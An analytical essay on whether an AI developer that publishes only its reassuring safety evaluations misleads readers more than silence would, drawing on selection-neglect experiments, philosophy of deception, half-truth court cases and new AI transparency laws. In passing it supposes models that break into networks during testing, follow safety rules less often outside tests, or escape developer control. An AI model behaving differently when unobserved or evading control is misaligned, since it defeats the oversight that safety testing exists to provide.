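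Most senders did what the company with six evaluations did and showed their best balls. The receivers partly allowed for this. When the sender had drawn a single ball and it was an A, they put the chance of a red urn at 82% on average, which is what the contents of the urns imply. When the A came from 50 draws, they put it at 64%. A yellow urn will produce at least one A in 50 draws more than 99% of the time, so if every sender had shown his best ball, the right answer would have been close to 50%.

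Across the sessions in which senders could choose which balls to show, receivers' guesses were about 5 to 12 percentage points too high. Receivers lowered their guesses to account for selection, but only by roughly two-thirds to four-fifths as much as they should have. They may have done better than Enke's participants because a sender with an obvious motive reminds people to be suspicious, but the tasks differ in too many other ways to be sure. Selection also destroyed much of the information. When senders could show three balls, the correlation between the receiver's guess and the urn's real color was 0.59 if the sender had drawn only three and 0.15 if the sender had drawn 50.

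Receivers made mistakes of about the same size when a sender showed them nothing. But senders with plenty of balls to choose from almost always showed some, filling 95 to 100% of the places available to them. Farina and colleagues conclude that forcing senders to disclose a set number of items would achieve little in such cases. By the same reasoning, requiring developers to publish at least four evaluations would have changed nothing for the company that published its best four.

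Some senders refused to play this way. When the urn was yellow, they held back their good balls and often showed bad ones, although it cost them money. They made up 9% of the senders who chose three balls from ten and 17% of those who chose three from 50. The rules did not allow lying, so they must have been avoiding the false impression.

Other experiments suggest that the problem extends beyond urns. In *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, senders had one or two attributes they could reveal. Those with two revealed more bad news, because they expected that disclosing only one would make receivers suspicious about the other. The receivers did not become more suspicious. Someone who reads about one danger in a partial safety report is in a similar position, since she might ask why she has heard nothing about the next. Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024), in *Everyday Econometricians*, found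 strong selection neglect in an investment game in which people learned from the outcomes of others. The bias was worse when those others were more sophisticated, presumably because skilled investors avoid bad projects, so their record makes investing look easy. People in that game formed a false picture even though nobody was trying to mislead them.

### Are readers of system cards any better?

Most of these participants were students playing for small sums, whereas the people who read system cards closely are often specialists. A regulator or a security analyst has more time and more at stake. She can ask the company what else it tested, or compare its report with a competitor's and notice a missing evaluation. Some evidence suggests that ability and experience help. Enke found less neglect among people with better school grades, and in many of Farina and colleagues' sessions, receivers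 became more skeptical over the rounds. Even so, specialists may be less of a safeguard than they appear, because businesses and members of the public often rely on someone else's summary of the report, which probably omits the details that might arouse suspicion.

In other ways the laboratory tasks were easier. Participants knew how many numbers or balls there were. Farina and colleagues told receivers this so that any mistakes would come from poor reasoning about selection and not from wrong beliefs about the size of the pool, and they point out that receivers in real life often don't know it. A system card is also far more complicated than four numbers on a screen, and complexity made Enke's participants more neglectful. Finally, receivers in the urn experiment learned the urn's color and which balls the sender had drawn after every round, whereas someone who underestimates a model's dangers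 because a result is missing may never find out that it was missing.

The reader who ends up at 2% in the six-evaluation example isn't necessarily showing selection neglect, because she has no way of knowing that there were six evaluations and she reasons well from what she was told. She could protect herself only by distrusting every company that reports clean results, which would be unfair to one that ran four evaluations and passed them all. The experiments are about what happens after she learns that something is missing. They suggest that telling her about the omission would help her a good deal, but less than giving her the missing results, since even people who know exactly how someone chose the evidence tend to believe it too much.

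## Why would speaking create a duty that silence does not?

Publishing only four of the six results leaves readers further from the truth than silence would. But a company that owed nobody its results may still ask why publishing four should oblige it to publish the other two. Philosophers have given several answers, each based on a different fact about the speaker, so a company may have a good defense against one and none against another.

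### Who produced the false belief?

The simplest answer is about causation.

1. Someone who produces a false belief in another person is answerable for it in a way that someone who merely leaves a belief alone is not.
2. The company that publishes only its four reassuring results produces a false belief about the testing, while the company that publishes nothing leaves its readers' beliefs as they were.
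3. So the first company has to put its readers right. The second does not, unless it owed them the information for some other reason.

The argument depends on a distinction between producing a belief and leaving it alone. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan proposed one in 1977, summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on lying and deception. In positive deception, a person gains a false belief or keeps one she would otherwise have given up, while in negative deception she loses a true belief or never acquires it. The deceiver can either cause each of these four outcomes (commission) or allow it (omission). That makes eight kinds of deception, and an AI company could be guilty of any of them.

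| What happens to the reader | The company brings it about | The company lets it happen |
|---|---|---|
| She gains a false belief | It publishes four good results as if there were no others | It reads a draft news story that overstates its testing and does not object |
| She keeps a false belief | It publishes the four results just as she begins to doubt that all went well | It does not correct a customer who already thinks all went well |
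| She loses a true belief | It talks an analyst out of a correct suspicion | It watches the analyst talk herself out of it |
| She never gains a true belief | It deletes the test logs before an auditor arrives | It publishes nothing |

The company's omission of two results misleads people only because of the four results it printed, though the company might protest that it only left something out. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) similarly distinguishes paltering, which it defines as actively using true statements to give a misleading impression, from passively omitting something relevant.

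Chisholm and Feehan would count publishing nothing as deception too, but other philosophers, including Mahon, would not. In the encyclopedia's example, not knowing the capital of Estonia is different from thinking it is Riga, and keeping people ignorant is not the same as deceiving them. This seems right about the readers who stay at 20% when the company is silent, because they know that they don't know how the testing went.

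"Produces" is harder to define. If the silent company had published its results, its readers would have known better, so its silence also helps to explain what they believe. To say that silence left their beliefs unchanged, we need a baseline, and the natural one is what they would have believed if the company had never addressed them. Against that baseline, silence changes nothing, while the half-truth moves a reader from 20% to 2%.

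The answer can also change as we learn more. Sakama and Caminada (2010), in *The Many Faces of Deception*, translated Chisholm and Feehan's categories into formal logic. They found that deception involves causal reasoning in which a new fact can overturn an earlier conclusion. Suppose a regulator had heard a rumor that every test went well and would have gone on believing it whatever the company did. Once we know this, we can't say the four-result report produced her belief, or even sustained it. On the causal argument, the company is then no more to blame than one that stayed silent. Most people would still think it had done something wrong, so the duty must rest on more than causation.

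### Inviting people to rely on you

Suppose a strong swimmer has no duty to go in after a drowning stranger. He sets off anyway, and the people on the beach put down their ropes and stop looking for a boat. Cold water is then not a good enough reason for him to turn back halfway, because the others gave up their own rescue attempts when he seemed to be making one.

1. Anyone who invites others to rely on him must take reasonable care that they can do so safely, even if he was free not to invite them.
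2. A company that publishes a report on its safety evaluations invites readers to rely on it for how the testing went.
3. So the company must take reasonable care that the report gives them a true picture of the testing.

A regulator who would have investigated at 20% but does nothing at 2% has given up an investigation because she relied on the company's report. The argument also covers the regulator who believed the rumor. She would have been wrong without the report, but the company still asked her to rely on it. Some lawyers reason similarly. Gergen (2011), in *Negligent Misrepresentation as Contract*, argues that the essence of a claim over a careless misstatement is "invited reliance", which makes it more like a claim over a broken promise than courts have recognized.

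In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon derives the duty to keep promises from more general duties about the expectations we lead people to form. In one of his examples, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on promises, two strangers from different societies stand on opposite banks of a river, each with the other's hunting weapon at his feet. Scanlon thinks they can bind themselves to return the weapons even though they share no custom of promising. This matters for AI companies because system cards are recent and have few settled customs. If Scanlon is right, a company that has led readers to expect a full list of its evaluations can have a duty to provide one, even if no industry rule requires it.

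Scanlon states several principles of this kind. Principle M, which Lee quotes in full in *Scanlon's Principle M*, is about getting someone to do what you want by leading her to expect something in return. Without special justification, you may not do this if you don't intend to provide what she expects and can foresee that she will suffer a significant loss. Principle F covers promises and other assurances. If you have deliberately assured someone that you will do something, knowing that she wants the assurance, and you both understand what is going on, you must do it unless she releases you or you have a special justification.

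Both principles concern what the speaker is going to do, whereas the company misleads its readers about what has already happened. Extending the principles to cover this seems a small step, since a person can lose as much by being wrong about a fact as about a favor. But the company cannot make the expectation come true, as Principle F requires, because it cannot turn two worrying results into reassuring ones. Pomona College's *Criticism of Hume on Promises* (2023) explains that Scanlon's other principles let a speaker warn the other person that she is mistaken or compensate her for her loss. The duty to complete is closer to these, since the company can meet it by telling readers about the other two results before they act on the report.

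Critics have found Scanlon's account of promises circular. You trust my promise because I am obliged to keep it, yet I am obliged to keep it because you trust me. The philosophers Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace avoid the circle by saying that the initial trust comes from an existing social practice. Van Roojen, in *Scanlon's Promising Proposal and the Right Kind of Reasons to Believe*, replies that they then have to explain why anyone kept promises before the practice existed. The duty to complete a partial account need not be circular in this way, because readers have a reason to assume that a report is complete besides the author's duty to make it so. As Grice's work suggests, people expect a helper to hand them the right number of screws because that is part of helping with the job, whatever they think about his moral duties.

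### Shouldn't readers look after themselves?

Some philosophers hold the listener partly responsible for being misled. Alexander and Sherwin (2003), in *Deception in Morality and Law*, discuss the legal scholar Stuart Green, who thinks a liar gives a kind of warranty that his words are true. In his view, someone who merely misleads gives no warranty, and his victim contributes to her own mistake by drawing an inference and failing to ask. Alexander and Sherwin answer that victims of lies also draw inferences, since all communication depends on them. In both cases the victim has only applied the ordinary rules for understanding what others mean, which is not enough to shift responsibility away from the deceiver.

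A reader of the four results also has no reason to ask about a fifth, because the report has led her to think there are only four. Even if she is suspicious, she may have nobody to ask, since she is reading a published document.

The objection applies better to deception that doesn't address anyone. Kant saw nothing wrong with packing your bags in front of people so that they would think you were leaving town, because they have no right to expect your actions to express your mind. The philosopher Jonathan Adler, whom Alexander and Sherwin also discuss, points out that packing a bag does not invite anyone to draw a conclusion, whereas a misleading answer does. If a developer's executives let journalists see them cheerfully using the new model in their own offices, that may be like packing a bag, but publishing a document headed "Safety evaluation results" is much more like answering a question.

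Readers seldom fully discount what a company reports about its own products, so the company usually can't defend itself by saying that nobody was misled. The receivers in the urn experiment knew that senders profited from misleading them and still corrected too little, and they at least knew how many balls the sender had drawn. The defense would be good if every reader knew how the company had chosen its results, because the report would then leave no false picture to complete.

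Scanlon considers a similar defense in the case of a profligate friend who has broken so many promises that nobody believes his next one. It would be odd if he could escape the obligation by being unreliable enough. According to the encyclopedia, Daniel Friedrich and Nicholas Southwood conclude that he is bound because he invited others to trust him, whether or not they do. A company that publishes a safety report to reassure people has also invited their trust, so it can hardly plead afterward that it expected nobody to believe the report.

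Half-truths also harm honest speakers, because readers discount their reports too. Alexander and Sherwin quote the philosopher G. J. Warnock, who thought the real damage of deception lay less in the false beliefs than in the suspicion it spreads, because trustworthy speakers look the same as the rest. A company that ran four evaluations and passed them all is trusted less because another ran six and hid two. Pure silence does less of this damage, since it gives nobody a new reason to disbelieve a report.

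### Steering someone else's judgment

The argument so far does not depend on why the company left the two results out. If the company omitted them to make readers think better of the model, those readers have a further complaint.

1. It is wrong, without a strong justification, to steer another person's judgment by a method that works only while she doesn't know about it.
2. Publishing the reassuring results and hiding how one chose them is such a method.
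3. So the company wrongs its readers unless it reveals either the missing results or how it made the selection.

One familiar explanation of why lying is wrong, as Alexander and Sherwin describe it, is that a lie distorts the listener's reasoning and uses it for the liar's ends. On this view, the listener can object to having been given a false belief even if it has no further consequences. Alexander and Sherwin see no substantial difference between lying and saying something true but misleading. They also report the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's reading of Kant, according to which nobody can knowingly agree to be deceived.

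We can test a disclosure policy by imagining that the company announces it. If a company announced that it publishes every clean result and nothing else, the policy would defeat its own purpose, because readers could then allow for the missing results. A company that publishes nothing about any of its models could announce that policy without changing what anyone believes about the models.

However, some silences also fail the test. Suppose the company publishes all six results when they are all good and publishes nothing when any of them is bad. None of its reports is a half-truth. But someone who sees no report on a new model, and doesn't know the policy, still puts the danger at 20%. If she knew the policy, she would realize that at least one result was worrying, and on the figures used earlier she would put the danger at about 34%. This company steers her judgment by choosing when to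 publish, much as the other company does by choosing which results to publish. A company therefore can't escape the argument from manipulation just by making every report it publishes complete.

### Careless speakers

The scientists who left out two evaluations because they sincerely thought them badly designed were not trying to manipulate anyone. In *Learning About Deception From Lawyers*, Shiffrin (2019) says philosophers have paid too little attention to people like them. Legal rules often recognize negligent deception, and she urges philosophers to stop treating deception only as a kind of manipulation. She thinks we need to ask when cooperating and depending on each other for knowledge makes one person responsible for what another believes.

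The reasoning would apply to the company roughly as follows. People who ask others to depend on them for knowledge owe them reasonable care about what their words will lead them to believe. Readers of a system card depend on the company because they can't run the tests themselves. A reasonably careful author would see that readers would assume four results were all of them if no others were mentioned. So the scientists owe their readers the other results, whatever they intended by leaving them out.

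Shiffrin also argues that negligent deception may be wrong even when deceiving someone on purpose about the same thing would be permissible. For example, a family may let a daughter think for an afternoon that nobody has remembered her birthday if they are throwing her a surprise party that evening. If they give her the same impression through carelessness, they don't have that excuse. Similarly, a company that hides a result to keep it from criminals at least has a reason that others can examine, while a company that forgot to include the result does not.

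Shiffrin leaves open what separates negligent deception from an ordinary misunderstanding. Another of Scanlon's principles, which requires due care over the expectations we create, suggests two limits. The expectation must be reasonable, and the speaker must have good reason to think that people who rely on it will suffer a significant loss. A reader who concluded from "4/4 passed" that nothing had gone wrong would have a complaint, but one who decided from a system card's cheerful design that the model could run a hospital unsupervised would not.

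Reasonable care need not take much work. One person who had no part in the testing could read the draft and say what she would conclude from it, and the scientists could tell her whether she was right. If she points out a gap and they leave the report as it is, they are misleading people knowingly rather than carelessly.

### Can a free gift wrong the person who receives it?

The company might still feel unfairly treated. It had no duty to publish anything, so it could argue that it didn't wrong readers by giving them four true facts, which was more than anyone owed them.

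Many everyday duties begin only when someone chooses to help. Nobody has to pick up a hitchhiker, but a driver who does must not leave her on an unlit highway ten miles later. She would be closer to her destination but worse off than when she started. The reader who moves from 20% to 2% is in a similar position.

The objection is stronger when the half-truth leaves the reader closer to the truth than silence would, as it does if only one of the six results was worrying and the company published the other five. If only causation mattered, she would have little to complain about. But the company asked her to rely on its report for how the testing went, and the report was wrong about that. Silence was also not the only alternative, since the company could have added the sixth result in a sentence. She can complain that it didn't, even though silence would have served her worse. Her complaint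 is smaller than that of the reader whose estimate was left at 2% when it should have been 37%.

The company's freedom to stay silent makes a misleading report harder to excuse. People usually have most sympathy for a misleading truth when the speaker is cornered. In a story philosophers often tell, Saint Athanasius was rowing on a river when he met persecutors who did not recognize him and asked where Athanasius was. He replied that Athanasius was not far away, and they hurried on. Silence might have given him away. Adler thinks we should remain more lenient toward misleading than toward lying, because misleading gives people a "safety valve" when the truth would be destructive and a lie would be worse. A company that volunteers a safety report is not cornered, because nobody was asking and it could have said nothing.

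### Is silence really so different?

The philosopher Jennifer Saul's argument directed at the distinction between lying and misleading might also seem to threaten Lycan's break between misleading and not revealing. As Barber (2019) summarizes it in *Lying, Misleading, and Dishonesty*, if one way of deceiving is worse than another, the difference must lie in the outcome, the motive or the method. Lying and misleading can have the same outcome and motive, and Saul thinks the method matters no more than whether an attacker uses a knife or a gun, so someone who has to deceive may as well "just go ahead and lie".

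Suppose a regulator believes a rumor that every test went well. Two companies have the same six results, only four of them clean, and both want her to go on believing the rumor. One says nothing, and the other publishes the four clean results. She would have kept the belief in either case, so the outcome and the motive are the same. If method never matters, the second company has done nothing worse than the first.

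Barber agrees with Saul about lying and misleading but thinks that the method of deception sometimes matters. If I want a bicycle that you rarely use, I can ask you for it or take it in the night. My motive and the result are the same, but only taking it is theft. Barber thinks that dishonest communication is likewise a wrong in itself, separate from the attempt to deceive. The wrong lies in what a speaker expresses, whether he states it or insinuates it. The company that publishes its four clean results expresses something false about its testing. The silent company may be taking advantage of the regulator's mistake, but because it expresses nothing, it has not abused the practice that lets people learn from what others tell them.

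This seems to be the right way to defend Lycan's break, and it shows that the break does not depend on the use of words. Alexander and Sherwin point out that people learn to take meaning from all kinds of indirect and wordless conduct, and that using any of it to plant false beliefs damages trust. The break is between a company conveying something false and conveying nothing, so a silence that readers will reasonably take for an all-clear belongs with the four-result report.

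### If the company already owed a warning

The comparison is hardest when silence would also be wrong. Suppose the company had a duty to warn network defenders that its model had broken into a computer network during testing. Saying nothing would wrong them, and publishing only its four reassuring results would both leave them unwarned and deceive them. How much worse does the deception make the wrong?

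The answer depends partly on what the defenders would have done. Suppose they take expensive precautions whenever they think the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds some threshold. As before, they would put that chance at 37% after a full account, 20% after silence and 2% after the half-truth. If their threshold is 10%, they take precautions when the company is silent but not when it publishes the half-truth, so the deception causes all the harm. If their threshold is 30%, they take precautions only after a full account, so silence leaves them as exposed as the half-truth does, and the harm comes from the company's failure to warn them.

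Even with the higher threshold, the half-truth wrongs its readers in a way that silence would not. Pomona College gives Scanlon's example of a man who has you promise not to tell an embarrassing story about him. He would have acted the same without the promise, but you would still wrong him by breaking it. The defenders who read the report wanted to know how the testing went, and the company gave them an assurance it knew was hollow. They can object to that whether or not it changed what they did.

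The two wrongs may also have different victims. Van Roojen notes that a duty based on Scanlon's Principle F is naturally owed to the person whose expectations one raised, who is therefore the one entitled to an apology. The duty to complete is likewise owed to the people who rely on the report, while the duty to warn is owed to the people in danger, including those who have never heard of a system card. An investor who read the four results may have been deceived without being in danger, and a hospital that was never deceived may have been left unwarned of a risk to its network. Putting one wrong right does not settle the other, because a private call to the hospital leaves the investor with a false picture, and a corrected system card doesn't help a hospital that doesn't read it.

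If people know that companies must warn them about serious dangers and usually do, silence deceives them too, so the difference between speaking and staying silent is smaller. A detailed report will still probably convince them more thoroughly than no report.

A half-truth is therefore worse than silence when the same facts are at stake and the speaker's position is otherwise the same. But some silences are worse than some half-truths. The FTC classed the Geritol advertisements as deceptive and International Harvester's silence about its tractors as only unfair. Yet the silence was a much graver wrong, because drivers were badly burned by a danger the company had not disclosed, while most people misled by the advertisements probably lost little more than the price of a tonic.

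The same holds for AI companies. A developer that discovers its model gives real help with a biological weapon, and tells nobody who could act on it, does something far worse than one that leaves a few failed arithmetic tests out of a glowing report. If the first developer withdrew any reassuring reports it had already published, it would stop misleading new readers, but the people in danger would still have no warning.

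## How does the law separate silence from half-truth?

Judges have distinguished silence from half-truth for at least a century, mostly in disputes about land, shares and bills. The Restatement's illustration of the two planned streets closely follows one of these disputes. A buyer agreed to purchase a plot in Queens, New York, for a factory. The contract stated that the official map showed a new line for Weisse Avenue, on the east side of the plot, and that Acton Street might one day cross the northwest part. It did not mention Rutledge Street, which the same map showed cutting the plot roughly in half. The buyer found the street in the records before the closing date and refused to complete the purchase. It sued to get its down payment back, and the seller's side asked the court to enforce the sale.

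The New York Court of Appeals (1931) decided this case, *Junius Construction Co. v. Cohen*, for the buyer. Judge Benjamin Cardozo did not say that the seller had to mention any streets, but he wrote that once the seller chose to mention them, he "could not fairly stop half way". By listing two planned streets, the seller had made a "tacit representation" that there were no others, or at least none that would materially affect the land's value.

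The seller lost even though the map was a public record and the city dropped Rutledge Street from it while the case was pending. Cardozo also thought it made no difference whether the seller's silence was innocent or deceitful. He could ignore intent because the buyer only wanted to undo the sale, not to claim damages for fraud.

### A prospectus full of true figures

In the same year, English judges upheld a prison sentence for Lord Kylsant over a prospectus that contained no false figures. He was chairman of the Royal Mail Steam Packet Company, then the largest shipping group in the world. In June 1928 the company invited the public to buy debentures, a kind of company bond, on which the interest would cost it £100,000 a year. The prospectus gave the company's average earnings over the past decade as about £500,000 a year and listed the dividends it had regularly paid. Investors applied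 for more debentures than were on sale.

The ten-year average hid the fact that the company had made no trading profit since 1925. In 1927 it lost £507,000 on trading but reported a profit of £478,000 by drawing on reserves saved from its earnings during the First World War. It paid its dividends from the same reserves.

Kylsant received a twelve-month sentence under an 1861 statute that punished a director for publishing a written statement he knew to be "false in any material particular". Extracts from the appeal judgment, published by Tax Management India (1931), show that the trial judge did not require the jury to find particular words or figures false, and that the appeal judges approved. They cited earlier company cases, including one in which a judge had remarked that sometimes "half a truth is no better than a downright falsehood". According to the Hokitika Guardian's report of the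 ruling, *Lord Kylsant* (1931), Mr. Justice Avory explained that the regular dividends implied a sound company, when they had not come from current earnings.

An AI company would be doing something similar if it reported how often its models had obeyed their safety rules on average over three years, without saying that the newest model was by far the worst.

The jury had acquitted Kylsant of publishing false annual reports for 1926 and 1927, although the company had used the same hidden reserves in those years. Juries do not give reasons, but the accounts sent to shareholders mentioned an "adjustment of taxation reserves", while the prospectus gave outsiders no such hint. The appeal judges called the phrase somewhat abstruse, but shareholders who noticed it could at least have asked what it meant. A leading accountant also testified that firms of the highest repute used secret reserves in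 this way.

### Bills from an unlicensed clinic

Yarushka Rivera received counseling at a Massachusetts clinic owned by a subsidiary of Universal Health Services. Medicaid, the American public health program for people on low incomes, paid the bills. In 2009 she reacted badly to a drug prescribed there, and a few months later she died after a seizure, aged 17. Her mother and stepfather discovered that only one of the five people who had treated her was properly licensed. The supposed psychiatrist who prescribed the drug was a nurse who could not lawfully prescribe without supervision. The parents sued under the False Claims Act, a Civil War statute that penalizes anyone who knowingly sends the government a "false or fraudulent" claim for payment.

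The bills gave payment codes for services such as individual therapy and identification numbers for job titles, but did not state that the staff were licensed. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the company argued that a bill makes no representations, so it had only kept quiet about its staff. The government argued that every bill implies that the sender is legally entitled to the money. The Supreme Court did not choose between these arguments. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for a unanimous Court that these particular bills did more than ask for payment, because anyone who learned from one that a social worker had counseled a teenager would probably assume that the social worker had the required qualifications. The bills were therefore half-truths, like Cardozo's list of streets. Thomas also gave the example of a man who applied for a college job with a résumé that listed his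 past posts and then his "retirement", which he had spent in prison for a $12 million bank fraud.

Universal Health also argued that a partial account is fraudulent only if the speaker has revealed something unfavorable, as the seller in Queens did, and so seems to have disclosed everything. An AI company might well make the same argument. The Court rejected it in a footnote, quoting the Restatement's comment that a statement containing only favorable matters, with no reference to unfavorable ones, is as much a false representation as if every fact in it were untrue. A company that publishes only its four reassuring results therefore can't defend itself by saying that it left out all of the bad news instead of some of it.

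The Court sent the case back for the lower courts to decide whether the parents had alleged enough. It also required the missing fact to be material, meaning roughly that a reasonable person would consider it important in deciding what to do. The justices rejected the government's suggestion that a health contractor required to buy American staplers would commit fraud if it billed for its services without disclosing that its staplers were foreign.

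### The fuel oil that Macquarie did not mention

The same distinction is explicit in Rule 10b-5(b), the securities fraud rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. The rule applies to anyone buying or selling securities. It forbids untrue statements of material fact, and it forbids leaving out a material fact necessary to make "the statements made" not misleading.

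Macquarie Infrastructure Corporation owned a subsidiary that rented out large storage tanks for liquids, including No. 6 fuel oil, which is typically close to 3% sulfur. In 2016 the United Nations' shipping agency adopted a rule limiting the sulfur in ships' fuel to 0.5% by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the rule in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for No. 6 oil was declining, and its share price fell about 41%.

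An investor called Moab Partners sued. Its case, with the support it received from the government, went roughly as follows.

1. An SEC regulation called Item 303 requires companies to describe known trends and uncertainties that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on their sales or income.
2. Macquarie knew about the sulfur limit, which was such a trend, and did not describe it.
3. Investors know what Item 303 requires, so they take a report that mentions no such trend to mean that there is none.
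4. So Macquarie's silence misled them and broke Rule 10b-5(b).

The trial court dismissed the suit, but the appeals court in New York revived it, holding that breaking Item 303 was enough by itself to support a fraud claim. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Justice Sonia Sotomayor reasoned that a judge applying the rule must first find a statement and then ask whether the missing fact made it misleading. In a pure omission, there is no statement to examine. In her analogy, a child who ate a whole cake tells a half-truth if he tells his parents he had dessert, but not if he says nothing. A company can therefore break a duty to disclose without breaking Rule 10b-5(b).

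Sotomayor supported this reading with Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which applies to the registration statement a company files to sell securities to the public. Like Rule 10b-5(b), Section 11 covers false statements and misleading omissions, but it also covers the omission of a material fact "required to be stated therein". Congress therefore knew how to make companies liable for pure omissions when it wanted to. She added that those extra words would be redundant if leaving out a required fact always counted as a half-truth.

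The Court sent the case back without clearing Macquarie. It noted that investors may still sue when omitting a required fact turns a report into a half-truth, and that the SEC can enforce Item 303 itself. It declined to decide what counts as a "statement made", or when a statement is misleading enough to be a half-truth. These open questions cover almost everything a lawyer for an AI company would want to know about a partial safety report.

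### Is a list with one risk missing a half-truth?

Langevoort thinks the Court mistook a half-truth for silence. He accepts that a company deceives nobody if it files no report or openly refuses to answer Item 303, because investors then know that there is more to learn. He contrasts this with a hypothetical company that describes two serious trends in a seemingly complete report and leaves out a third, the threat to its fuel oil business. He sees no real difference between this company and the seller who listed two streets. In both cases the buyer naturally infers that the list is complete and loses money as a result. If anything, the buyer of the land was better placed, since he could look at the map. On this view, the "statement made" is the whole discussion of trends, and the missing trend makes it misleading.

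This seems right about the deception. It also answers Sotomayor's point about Section 11, because its extra words would still apply to a company that left out the entire discussion. Langevoort also objects to her point on historical grounds. He finds it laughable to suppose that the SEC left the words about required facts out of Rule 10b-5 on purpose. The SEC drafted the rule in a hurry by adapting a different section of the 1933 Act, and Item 303 did not exist until decades later.

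A court could resist Langevoort's view by asking how closely the missing item resembles the listed ones. A third planned street is the same kind of item as the other two. A limit on sulfur in ships' fuel may have little in common with, say, rising interest rates, except that both threaten profits. Langevoort expects defense lawyers to use this difference to confine half-truths to omissions on the same subject as the words around them, and he complains that a federal appeals court has already applied *Macquarie* reflexively in two cases. But four results under the heading "Safety evaluation results" look much more like a list of streets than a list of business trends, because the missing results came from the same model and the same round of testing and bear on the same question.

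The ruling matters because private lawsuits are the most feared penalty in this area. The Court was reassured that the SEC could still punish a company for a pure omission, but Langevoort notes that the SEC's heavier penalties mostly require proof of fraud. He raises the possibility, which he credits to Ann Lipton, of requiring whoever signs a company's report to certify that, to their knowledge, it omits no material information the rules require. A signatory who knew a required trend was missing would then be making a false statement rather than just staying silent. An AI company could be held to the same standard if its system card included a sentence stating that the card reports every safety evaluation the company ran.

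### Europe's rule on misleading omissions

Under Article 7 of the European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (2005), a business misleads consumers if it omits material information that the average consumer needs, in the circumstances, to make an informed decision, and the omission is likely to change that decision. Hiding such information, or giving it unclearly or too late, also counts as an omission. In International Harvester, a case about tractors, the FTC refused to call a pure omission deceptive because buyers can be mistaken about anything. A European consumer who bought a garden tractor with the same fuel tank would not need to find a misleading statement in the brochure. The Directive addresses the FTC's concern by limiting which facts matter and by allowing for the space and time available to the seller.

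The Directive protects only people buying for private purposes, so it would do little for most readers of a system card. A subscriber choosing between chatbots has little use for knowing that one of them can break into computer networks, but she might well choose differently if she learned that it follows its safety rules less often outside tests, especially if she was choosing for her child. Neither an investor nor a business that builds on the model could rely on the Directive in either case.

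### What the new AI laws require

California's Senate Bill 53 (2025), or SB 53, has applied since January 2026 to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It forbids them to make a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models, or about how they manage that risk. A catastrophic risk is a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

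SB 53's ban does not mention omissions, but that probably does not exclude half-truths. The statute used against Kylsant did not mention omissions either, nor does the phrase "false or fraudulent" that the Supreme Court interpreted in *Escobar*, and judges in both cases found that a half-truth was covered. The argument is easier under SB 53 because the word "misleading" would add nothing to "false" if a literally true statement could never break the law. A company that published only its four reassuring results as its findings on catastrophic risk would therefore be in danger of breaking it. The ban does not cover pure silence, because it requires a statement.

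Another part of the law requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. The report can form part of a system card. A smaller developer's report need only contain basic facts, such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. A large developer, with annual revenue above $500 million, must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and the state can fine it for failing to publish a compliant report. This resembles the clause on required facts in Section 11. If a large developer has six results from those assessments, it must publish something about them, and if it publishes only four, it may have broken both parts of the law.

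The duty has gaps. It covers assessments made under the developer's own published framework for managing catastrophic risk, so the framework partly determines what the developer has to report. The law does not specify how detailed a summary must be. A developer that uses a model internally and never releases it does not have to publish a report. It sends a summary of its risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and the public has no right to see that summary.

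California's code exempts a statement from the ban if it "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". The scientists who sincerely thought that two evaluations were badly designed acted in good faith, but they would still have to show that omitting those evaluations without saying so was reasonable. The law therefore covers the careless speakers who interest Shiffrin as well as dishonest ones. In this respect it is stricter than section 529 of the Restatement, which covers only people who know or believe that they are misleading someone.

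The penalties are mild. An analysis by the California Assembly lists the exemption among late changes to the bill, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. The lower figure is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. The ban also covers smaller frontier developers, but the law sets no penalty for them. Only the state's Attorney General can sue under this law, so a hospital or business that relied on a misleading report cannot.

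Outsiders will also struggle to discover that a result is missing. SB 53 deals with this partly by protecting employees who assess or manage the most serious risks. A developer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General that it has broken the law, or use a contract to stop them from doing so. In the six-evaluation example, someone who helped run the other two tests is the person most likely to expose the half-truth.

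#### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally mentioned omissions. The National Law Review describes a version that barred developers from knowingly making "false or materially misleading statements or omissions" in documents produced under the Act. The governor signed the Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The current ban closely follows California's and covers materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's summary in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

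The amendment weakened the ban in one way and seems to have strengthened it in two others. Under the old wording, a prosecutor could have pointed to an omission in a document without first identifying a statement that the omission made misleading, the step at which Moab failed. But the old wording applied only to documents produced under the Act, and only to developers who acted knowingly. The summary of the new ban contains neither limit, so the ban could apply to an interview or a blog post as well as a system card. For half-truths, which always involve a statement, the amendment looks like an improvement overall.

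Legal summaries disagree about the fines. BillTrack50 gives a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives a maximum of $1 million per violation. As in California, private citizens cannot sue. New York's attorney general enforces the law, according to IRMI, which publishes guidance on risk and insurance.

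Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in 2026. According to a July 2026 summary by Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028. An auditor with access to the test logs could find out that the developer ran six evaluations, which readers cannot learn from a report that gives only four results.

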